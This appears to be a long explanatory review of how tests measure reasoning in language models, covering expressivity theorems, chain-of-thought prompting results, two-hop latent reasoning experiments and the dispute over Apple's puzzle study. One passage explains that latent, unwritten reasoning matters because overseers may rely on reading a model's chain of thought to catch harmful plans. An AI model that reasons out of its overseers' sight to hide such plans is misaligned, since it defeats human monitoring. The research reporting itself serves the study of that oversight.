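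The same proof also applies to ordinary models, which have no looping, on inputs of limited length. For n swaps, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, some setting of the parameters lets a 32-layer model track 64 swaps in a single pass, and an 80-layer model about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives somewhat higher limits, 107 and 440,000. For graph connectivity, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens for n points, or about two million for 128.

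Merrill and Sabharwal then checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Widening a six-layer model, so that it stored more numbers per token, helped far less, with each doubling of the width adding only about seven rearrangements to the length. These figures describe the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run would do worse.

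Blank tokens, also called padding or filler, add computation without adding written content. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with enough blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The blanks let the network do more work in parallel but don't add sequential steps, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also points out, so they don't solve the cup problem. These proofs use a simplified form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the width of the model matter little, provided the model has enough memory per token to tell positions apart.

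Blanks can help in practice too. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large openly available model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations by putting meaningless filler between question and answer. Earlier commercial models had gained nothing from dots. A test that requires an immediate answer can therefore understate what a model can work out, even without writing out its reasoning.

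### From theorem to trained model

Merrill and Sabharwal state the main limits of their theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. It applies to inputs that are "large enough", but it doesn't specify a size. It is consistent with a model that tracks every list of up to 100,000 swaps and fails on longer ones, a failure few users would ever notice. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, so it doesn't by itself rule out a model that is right 99% of the time, although related results sometimes rule out good approximations too. It no longer applies once the model takes its own output as input, which chatbots do whenever they write more than one token. Of the four readings of "it cannot do X", the theorem supports the broadest, but only for a type of system that excludes most everyday uses of language models.

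Theorems that a transformer can do something show that suitable parameters exist, often by constructing them by hand, but training may never find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), subtitled "But Only with the Right Data", cites earlier work in which connectivity became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers also struggled more than older recurrent networks, which update a running state token by token, on tracking tasks easier than the cup problem. A model may fail a test on such a task because the task is hard to learn in training, even if no theorem rules out success.

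In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers are limited in composition, the combining of simple steps into longer solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal cite their finding that GPT-4 reasoned less well as the chain of steps a problem required grew deeper. The TC⁰ theorem does not imply that transformers must fail at multiplication, even though multiplication looks like a long chain of steps. Li and colleagues note that multiplication and division of n-digit binary numbers are both in TC⁰. A circuit can compute all the partial products at once and add them at a fixed depth, without carrying digits one column at a time as people do on paper.

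The problem of the tins and the 13 shops is also in TC⁰, and would be even if its numbers had hundreds of digits, because three fixed-depth circuits run in sequence still have a fixed total depth. Li and colleagues also proved that fixed-depth transformers can represent every problem in TC⁰ if their width can grow with the input. The limit to TC⁰ therefore can't explain why a model gets a long product wrong. The model may be too small, or its training may not have found a method that works.

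By contrast, theorists conjecture that there is no parallel shortcut for squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime, and repeating this many times. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task. The models had difficulty learning to give the final answer directly, but training them to write out each intermediate result raised their accuracy sharply. A transformer with one layer can represent this step-by-step method.

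## How prompts and written reasoning change measured ability

Having a model write out its reasoning can also raise its score without further training. In 2022, several groups took models that had done badly on multi-step problems, changed only the prompt, and got far higher scores. The earlier scores had recorded the models' performance accurately but badly underestimated their abilities.

### Solved examples that show the working

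Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two few-shot prompts built on the same eight solved problems. The plain prompt gave only the answers to these problems, while the chain-of-thought prompt also showed the working. In shortened form, with one example each, the prompts and the model's replies look like this:

| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
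|---|---|---|
| Solved example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? Answer: 11. | Same problem. 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Answer: 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | Same question |
| Model's reply | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9. |

Wei and colleagues ran both prompts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the one about the tins. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them with the plain prompt and 56.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The previous record was 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers.

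The gain depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Size of PaLM (parameters) | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Making the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model almost nine times larger added about 8 percentage points with plain prompts and 27 with written steps, so a forecaster who saw only the plain scores would have underestimated the effect of size. Small models gained nothing from written steps because they tended to write fluent but illogical ones. The gain also depended on the difficulty of the problems. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt on problems that needed a single operation, but on MultiArith, where problems need several, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

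Wei and colleagues concluded that plain prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. Their own prompt did too, because PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 74.4% when several of the same researchers later sampled many chains of thought and took the majority answer.

### "Let's think step by step"

The solved examples might have taught the models part of the method, so Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left them out in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They began its answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue, then added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final number.

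| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without working | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Before these results, a careful tester could have tried a dozen differently worded prompts that all asked for an immediate answer, got low scores on all of them, and wrongly reported that the model could not do multi-step arithmetic.

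Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. Opening the answer with "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as the best phrase, while "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase. The phrases helped only when they led the model to write out its working. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a longer phrase, about working the problem out "to be sure we have the right answer". This phrase scored higher than the best hand-written one, with 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

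### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that some 450 researchers wrote to probe the limits of language models. For *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) selected 23 tasks that had enough questions, were simple to mark, and on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. The resulting set of 6,511 questions, BIG-Bench Hard, was in effect a list of things models supposedly could not do, based on results from prompts that asked for the answer directly.

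Suzgun and colleagues then gave the models three solved examples per task with the steps written out. One of the tasks, Web of Lies, describes people who each say whether someone else tells the truth, and asks whether the last of them does. With the plain prompt, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, which is what guessing would give. When it wrote out its steps, its score rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%. The flat scores with the plain prompt showed only that larger versions of PaLM were no better at solving the puzzle without writing anything down. Someone who saw only those scores could have wrongly concluded that a larger model wouldn't help.

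The improvement varied by model and by task. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, re-examined the published scores and found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, had gained more than PaLM or InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. Codex's average was high because of large gains on algorithmic tasks. On tasks about ordinary language, it improved little or got worse.

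Later models passed most of the remaining tasks. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that GPT-4 matched or beat people on 17 of the 23, although GPT-4 was a new model, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the improvement. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) that the best models were scoring above 90% on the whole set by early 2025. They also found faults in the tasks that allow spurious successes. Eight of the 23 have only two possible answers, and in another, which asks what shape a series of drawing commands produces, three line commands always mean a triangle.

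### Why written steps help

Written steps may help because they give the model more computation, which would fit the theorems on chain of thought. Wei and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by having models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA, an older Google model, scored 6.4% on GSM8K with dots, 6.5% with the plain prompt and 14.3% with written steps, so extra tokens alone did not improve its score. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a dot can't carry an intermediate result to the next step. The finding may not hold for newer models, since DeepSeek V3 did gain from meaningless filler.

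Writing may also help a model recall facts. For example, a model asked whether a pear would sink in water can first write that a pear is less dense than water, then use that fact to answer. To test whether worked examples help only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer, both in the examples and in the model's reply. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell back to 6.1%, so reading worked solutions is not enough to produce the gain. The test does not show whether writing a fact down helps, because the model wrote its facts after it had answered.

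A more sceptical explanation is that the model imitates the format of the examples and their logic hardly matters. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples for BIG-Bench Hard so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were right. One example claimed that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. The original prompts for at least three tasks already contained errors, such as (−61) × (−3) = 123.

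This experiment shows that the examples needn't be valid, but the model's own steps may still need to be. An invalid example may still lead the model to write out steps, and those steps may be valid. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found nearly all of them logically sound. Kojima's phrase also works, though it contains no reasoning to copy, which suggests that the prompt mainly gets the model to start writing steps and that those steps then improve its answers.

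*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mostly with carrying it out, and models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to a conventional solver. These results fit the explanation based on computation, at least for mathematics and logic.

### From prompts to training

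In 2022, users had to ask models for written steps. Developers soon began using post-training to make models write steps without being asked, and by 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so by default when given a reasoning problem. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early o1-preview, appeared from late 2024. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) traces them to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a program checks the final answer to determine the reward, for instance in mathematics or coding. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

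According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, developers have enabled smaller and smaller models to benefit from a chain of thought by fine-tuning them for it. They can also distill reasoning methods from a large model into one with orders of magnitude fewer parameters by training the small model on the large one's outputs. The failure of small models in 2022 was therefore poor evidence about what models of that size could learn.

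On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, in which Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 old tasks with a harder one, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply, and the two models may have differed in more than their training to reason. But the gap is much too large for a tester to assume that language models in general will fail a task because a general-purpose model does.

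As models began to reason unprompted, asking them to do so made less difference. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without explanation. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the average gain ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, while responses took 20–80% longer.

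Reasoning may still have improved the models' answers, even though asking for it had only small effects. The reasoning models reasoned under both instructions, so the experiment measured only the effect of asking. Many of the other models wrote out steps even when Meincke and colleagues gave them no instruction. In 2022 a tester could underestimate a model by forgetting to ask for steps, but with a newer model a tester is more likely to do so by forbidding them.

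Testers still have to choose how to prompt a model to reason, and the choice can change its score greatly. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), whose current version covers models from 2026, notes that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, adjust how much they reason automatically. It recommends telling them to "think hard" because this gave more consistent results than the automatic setting. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, a reasoning prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of the test. The same prompt lowered the scores of several other models.

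### Prompts that don't help

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of written steps and direct answers from 110 papers. On average, written steps added 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other areas combined, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 sets of questions, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

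Reasoning can make answers worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which o1-preview's accuracy on some tasks from cognitive psychology was up to 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o answering directly. A better average also doesn't guarantee reliability. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2% when it reasoned step by step.

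A prompt that doesn't help is also weak evidence that nothing will. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompts on abstract puzzles with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model. It concluded that prompt quality had little effect and that the models failed because they could not reason faithfully. But prompt quality had mattered in an earlier experiment, in which Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, much like the task GPT-3 had failed in Lacker's test. Two of them tried their best but could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

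### Gains that come from the format

Some apparent gains in reasoning come from the way the tester extracts the answer. Kojima and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. Guessing would be right half the time, but the model scored 12.8% without written steps. It scored 53.8% when the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is" instead of their usual phrase. Because the first score was so far below chance, the model was probably failing to give a usable yes or no.

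| Task and closing phrase | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, usual phrase | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| Coin flips, "The answer is" | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| StrategyQA, usual phrase | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| StrategyQA, "The answer is" | 54.3% | 52.3% |

On the coin task, changing the phrase cuts the gain from 79 points to 34. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the gain disappears. But on MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues got nearly the same large improvement with either phrase.

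A required answer format can also hide an ability. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* required answers in JSON, a strict machine-readable notation. At one level of the test, the reasoning prompt sharply reduced the share of valid JSON for 11 of 13 models, including a fall from 70.4% to 7.3% for Mistral-7B. Automated marking can't distinguish these formatting errors from failures to reason about space. More generally, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in the prompt or the scoring method could produce very different results from the same model.

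### Prompts that supply part of the solution

A successful prompt can also supply some of the ability the test is meant to measure. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this about a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Their examples spelled out the whole procedure, and the model only had to repeat it with new letters. The largest PaLM then solved almost every two-word name. To see whether it could extend the procedure, they kept the two-word examples and tested longer names. PaLM got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, whereas plain prompting failed on both. Kojima's phrase, "Let's think step by step", gives no hint about letters, yet it raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on four-word names from 0.2% to 57.6%, so much of the ability must already have been in that model.

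The examples for BIG-Bench Hard raise the same difficulty. In the task on expressions such as "not (not True)", the chain-of-thought examples began by stating that brackets come first, followed by "not", "and" and "or", while the plain examples gave only answers. A higher score with the longer prompt could come from the written steps, the stated rules or both. To measure the effect of the steps alone, a tester has to add the same rules to the plain prompt.

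## Experiments that reported failures of multi-step reasoning

A tester can get the prompt, answer format and marking right and still draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. Careful experiments led to two well-known claims about the limits of multi-step reasoning in language models. One is that models can't combine two facts unless they write down the intermediate step. The other is that even models trained to reason break down once a puzzle gets long enough. The models did fail in both sets of experiments, but later work changed how those failures could be interpreted.

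### Two facts and no written step between them

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a question about invented people, a model has to know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. With a chain of thought, it can write down "Hay" and then recall the birthplace. If it has to answer immediately, it must identify Hay and use the name internally, which is called latent reasoning.

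Two-step questions are a convenient test of latent reasoning because the tester can check each fact separately. Press and colleagues (2023) used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can recall both facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about real people and places. Llama 3 8B, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion parameters, could recall both facts for 1,029 two-step questions and answered 609 of them (59%) correctly. It answered 41% of the four-step questions correctly when it could recall all the facts. Under the same conditions, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, answered 44% of two-step questions and 19% of four-step questions correctly.

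Some of these successes may be spurious. If a tester asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the answer is the United States. A model could work this out from her birth year, 1984, but it could also guess the United States because Johansson is American. The training text may even state the combined fact somewhere. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how well models do without such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that their work showed that memorized answers can explain most, but not all, of the success on two-step questions. It also cites Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combine two facts, alongside others that take a shortcut.

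### Invented families

To rule out both memory and lucky associations, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of them, the demonstrated set, they fine-tuned models on the two single facts and on the two-step question, answered once with written steps and once directly. These examples showed the models the task and rewarded them for doing it. For the other 243 triplets, they trained the models only on the single facts and used the two-step questions as the test. With 30 paraphrases of every item, the training set contained 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 questions with answers.

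The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also inspect the probabilities for Llama and Qwen, which gave the correct city hardly more probability than a city taken from some other question. As with Gwern's check of GPT-3 on parity, this is more convincing evidence of failure than wrong answers alone.

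Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure. A network's layers run in order, so a model can only use "Hay" to look up a birthplace if it stores the birthplace in a later layer than the marriage. If the order were random and nothing else were wrong, about half the answers should have been right. They forced the correct order by training the marriages into Llama's earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally about a third of the way through the network. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

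The paper that appeared in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* had much better evidence than most reports of negative results. According to its subtitle, language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The models demonstrably knew the facts and could make the inference when they wrote out the steps, and two further attempts at elicitation had failed.

The 2025 version describes conditions in which models do combine facts without writing:

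| Where the model learned the first fact | Where it learned the second fact | Direct answers to two-step questions (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, in a separate document | Chance |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt | The prompt | Above chance |
| Fine-tuning | Pretraining | About 20% correct |

For the last row, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on invented facts about invented people. One was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, could only have come from Llama's original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It could therefore recall both facts for roughly 64% of the questions, and an accuracy of 20% means that it combined them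 in about three out of ten of those cases.

Some of these successes are better evidence than others. When both facts share a document, the name Russ comes shortly before the name Showing, so the model may learn to go straight from one to the other without using Hay, as Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest. When both facts are in the prompt, the model has to combine them but doesn't have to recall them. The experiment with Nadia requires both recall and combination, and no training text connects her with Odersky. A name like Hassan-Virtanen might help a model guess that someone was born in Finland, but it gives no clue to their favourite programming language.

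The new version has a new title, and its abstract describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". The original result still stands, but the researchers withdrew the generalization from one way of teaching facts to language models in general. That generalization mattered to them because they study whether overseers can catch a model's harmful plans by reading its chain of thought. If models could never combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, overseers could rely on the written reasoning much more.

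### Why a familiar second fact may help

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why Llama could combine a new fact with an old one but not two new ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned every fact individually, but saw only some of the facts combined in two-step questions. They learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in another two-step question during training, even if the first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

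Zhang and colleagues traced this to a division of labour between layers. When the question is where Hay was born, the lower layers find the city and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They had not learned to do that from training on single facts. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the network applied the same machinery twice, as in the looped transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal analysed. This version generalized to every type of two-step question in the test.

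The pattern fits the experiments with Llama. Nadia's love of Scala was new, but Scala and its creator had appeared in many kinds of text in Llama's original training data, probably including some that used the fact of who created Scala as a step in a longer inference. Hay's birthplace had appeared only as an isolated fact. This explanation extrapolates from small models to a larger one, and nobody can inspect Llama's original training text closely enough to confirm it.

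Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, draw the stronger conclusion that pretraining exposure limits how well models combine facts. They trained models with 124 to 774 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models reached about 97% accuracy on single facts and almost zero on two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the original training text, in nine mixtures. Accuracy on new two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. It remained at 1–2% in every mixture for people who had appeared only in single facts, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed that low for everyone.

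They conclude that people must appear in combined facts in a model's pretraining data before the model can reason about them in this way, and they argue that this would also hold for larger models. Their experiments support the conclusion for small models. Even the 76% may be partly spurious, since Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable method. But Llama answered some questions about Nadia, who had not appeared in its pretraining data at all, so at most the familiar fact in the chain needs to have appeared in combination with others during pretraining.

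The failures also occur with facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them seven short sentences. Three sentences each stated a person's birth year, three each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Most models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, and changes in wording and answer format didn't help. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and inserting 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences removed most of that advantage.

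Llama 3 8B succeeded when the facts were in the prompt, so 8 billion parameters can be enough for at least some questions of this kind. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after next-word training on one trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as much text and added post-training for the version used in the invented-family experiments. The extra text, the post-training or the questions themselves could explain the difference in results. Allen-Zhu's experiment shows that models learn this skill slowly from ordinary text, even when they train on a large amount of it.

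Larger models do much better. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to connect his age at death with that element. Without any written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The ability doesn't improve with every release, so testers have to measure it in each new model.

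*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested how often models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had the correct answer to a math problem before they wrote out the reasoning. They often did on grade-school problems, and the larger models did so more often, but the effect nearly disappeared on competition problems. The grade-school problems come from a public test set, so some of the early correct answers may have been memorized.

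The two-hop curse was wrong as a claim about language models in general, because the unusual way of teaching the facts caused the failure behind it. The failure was real for facts that a model learned only in separate fine-tuning documents. When models can't write out their reasoning, they still combine facts far less reliably than they recall them, and each extra step makes this worse. The size of that loss depends on the model and on how the facts appeared in its training, so a single set of questions can't establish it.

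### Puzzles that get longer

The claim about long puzzles concerns models that may write any amount up to a limit. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), used four puzzles to avoid relying on published mathematics problems, which models may have seen in training. A tester can make these puzzles longer without changing the rules, and a program checked every move.

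In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest of n discs, the player has to move the other n − 1 out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

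In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, five discs need at least 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, and beyond a certain length both kinds scored zero. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Most of them failed River Crossing with three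 or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

Two further results seemed to show that carelessness alone did not explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the length at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same length as before when the prompt included a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. The paper suggests that current methods may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

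### How small errors add up

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as discs are added, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model that makes each move correctly with probability q, independently of the others, completes it with probability q^(2ⁿ − 1). At 99.9% accuracy per move, it solves ten discs only about 36% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

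| Discs | Moves | 99% correct per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a graph of accuracy against discs drops steeply even if the model is equally reliable on every move. In the table, a small improvement in per-move accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the score on eight discs from 8% to 77%.

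This simple model explains part of Apple's data. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it should solve nine discs about 3% of the time and would have a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. The reported collapse at nine discs is therefore unsurprising. On longer puzzles, half of all attempts at this accuracy would contain a mistake by about move 104. Shojaee and colleagues report first mistakes at around move 100 for ten discs.

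A constant error rate doesn't explain all the data, however. With a constant rate, the first mistake should not come earlier in a larger puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve. Its reliability apparently fell as the puzzle grew. Length also can't explain the failures in River Crossing, where the first mistake came as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that long versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If that's right, the models failed because of what they happened to learn, and different training might fix this.

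### The objections and Apple's replies

Critics objected that the models had run out of tokens. If writing down one move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need some 330,000, five times the limit, so a failure at that size isn't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs from a revised version of the paper. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt required the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the final answer, about 82,000 tokens in total. For eight discs, however, both lists together take only about 5,000 tokens, and the models made their first mistake after 40 or 50 moves, so the limit can't explain those failures.

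It also cannot explain an example in *BeyondBench* (2025). Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, had to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then placed disc 5 on disc 3. After 40 more moves, its output stated that all the discs had arrived. This was at move 63, the number of moves required for six discs.

A simpler objection was that the first version of the paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models zero on them. These are the clearest spurious failures in the dispute. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models had already failed with three. The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, but the cause of the failure is less certain than they imply, because Claude 3.7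 Sonnet wrote in a reasoning trace for just two pairs that the constraint was not clear to it. Testing the same puzzle with a more plainly worded rule would show how much of the failure came from misreading.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) questions whether a list of moves measures reasoning. In its preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 instead wrote a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also points out that a long solution isn't necessarily a hard one. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. On every odd move, the player shifts the smallest disc one peg further in a fixed direction, and on every even move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. River Crossing takes far fewer moves, but the player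 has to search for them.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are very well known and were probably in the training data. A model that writes one may be repeating it from memory, in which case its success would not be evidence of problem-solving. They compare tool use to a student who wants to use software in an exam meant to test whether the student understands integration. The comparison fits River Crossing better than the Tower of Hanoi. Writing out 1,023 moves of a known procedure is more like dividing a number with hundreds of digits by hand, where one slip shows little about whether the student understands division.

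The experiment with the procedure in the prompt better separates discovering a method from carrying it out. The models were given a method and still failed, so their trouble lay in carrying it out. Critics suggested that supplying the procedure didn't help only because the models already knew it for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with the checkers puzzle, again without any real improvement. But the procedure they supplied for the checkers was just to try every legal move and back up when stuck. That adds almost nothing to the rules, so this second test is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions. Even for the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a recursive procedure that requires the model to keep track of many unfinished subtasks. The rule about the smallest disc requires less tracking, and a fair search for the best prompt would have included it.

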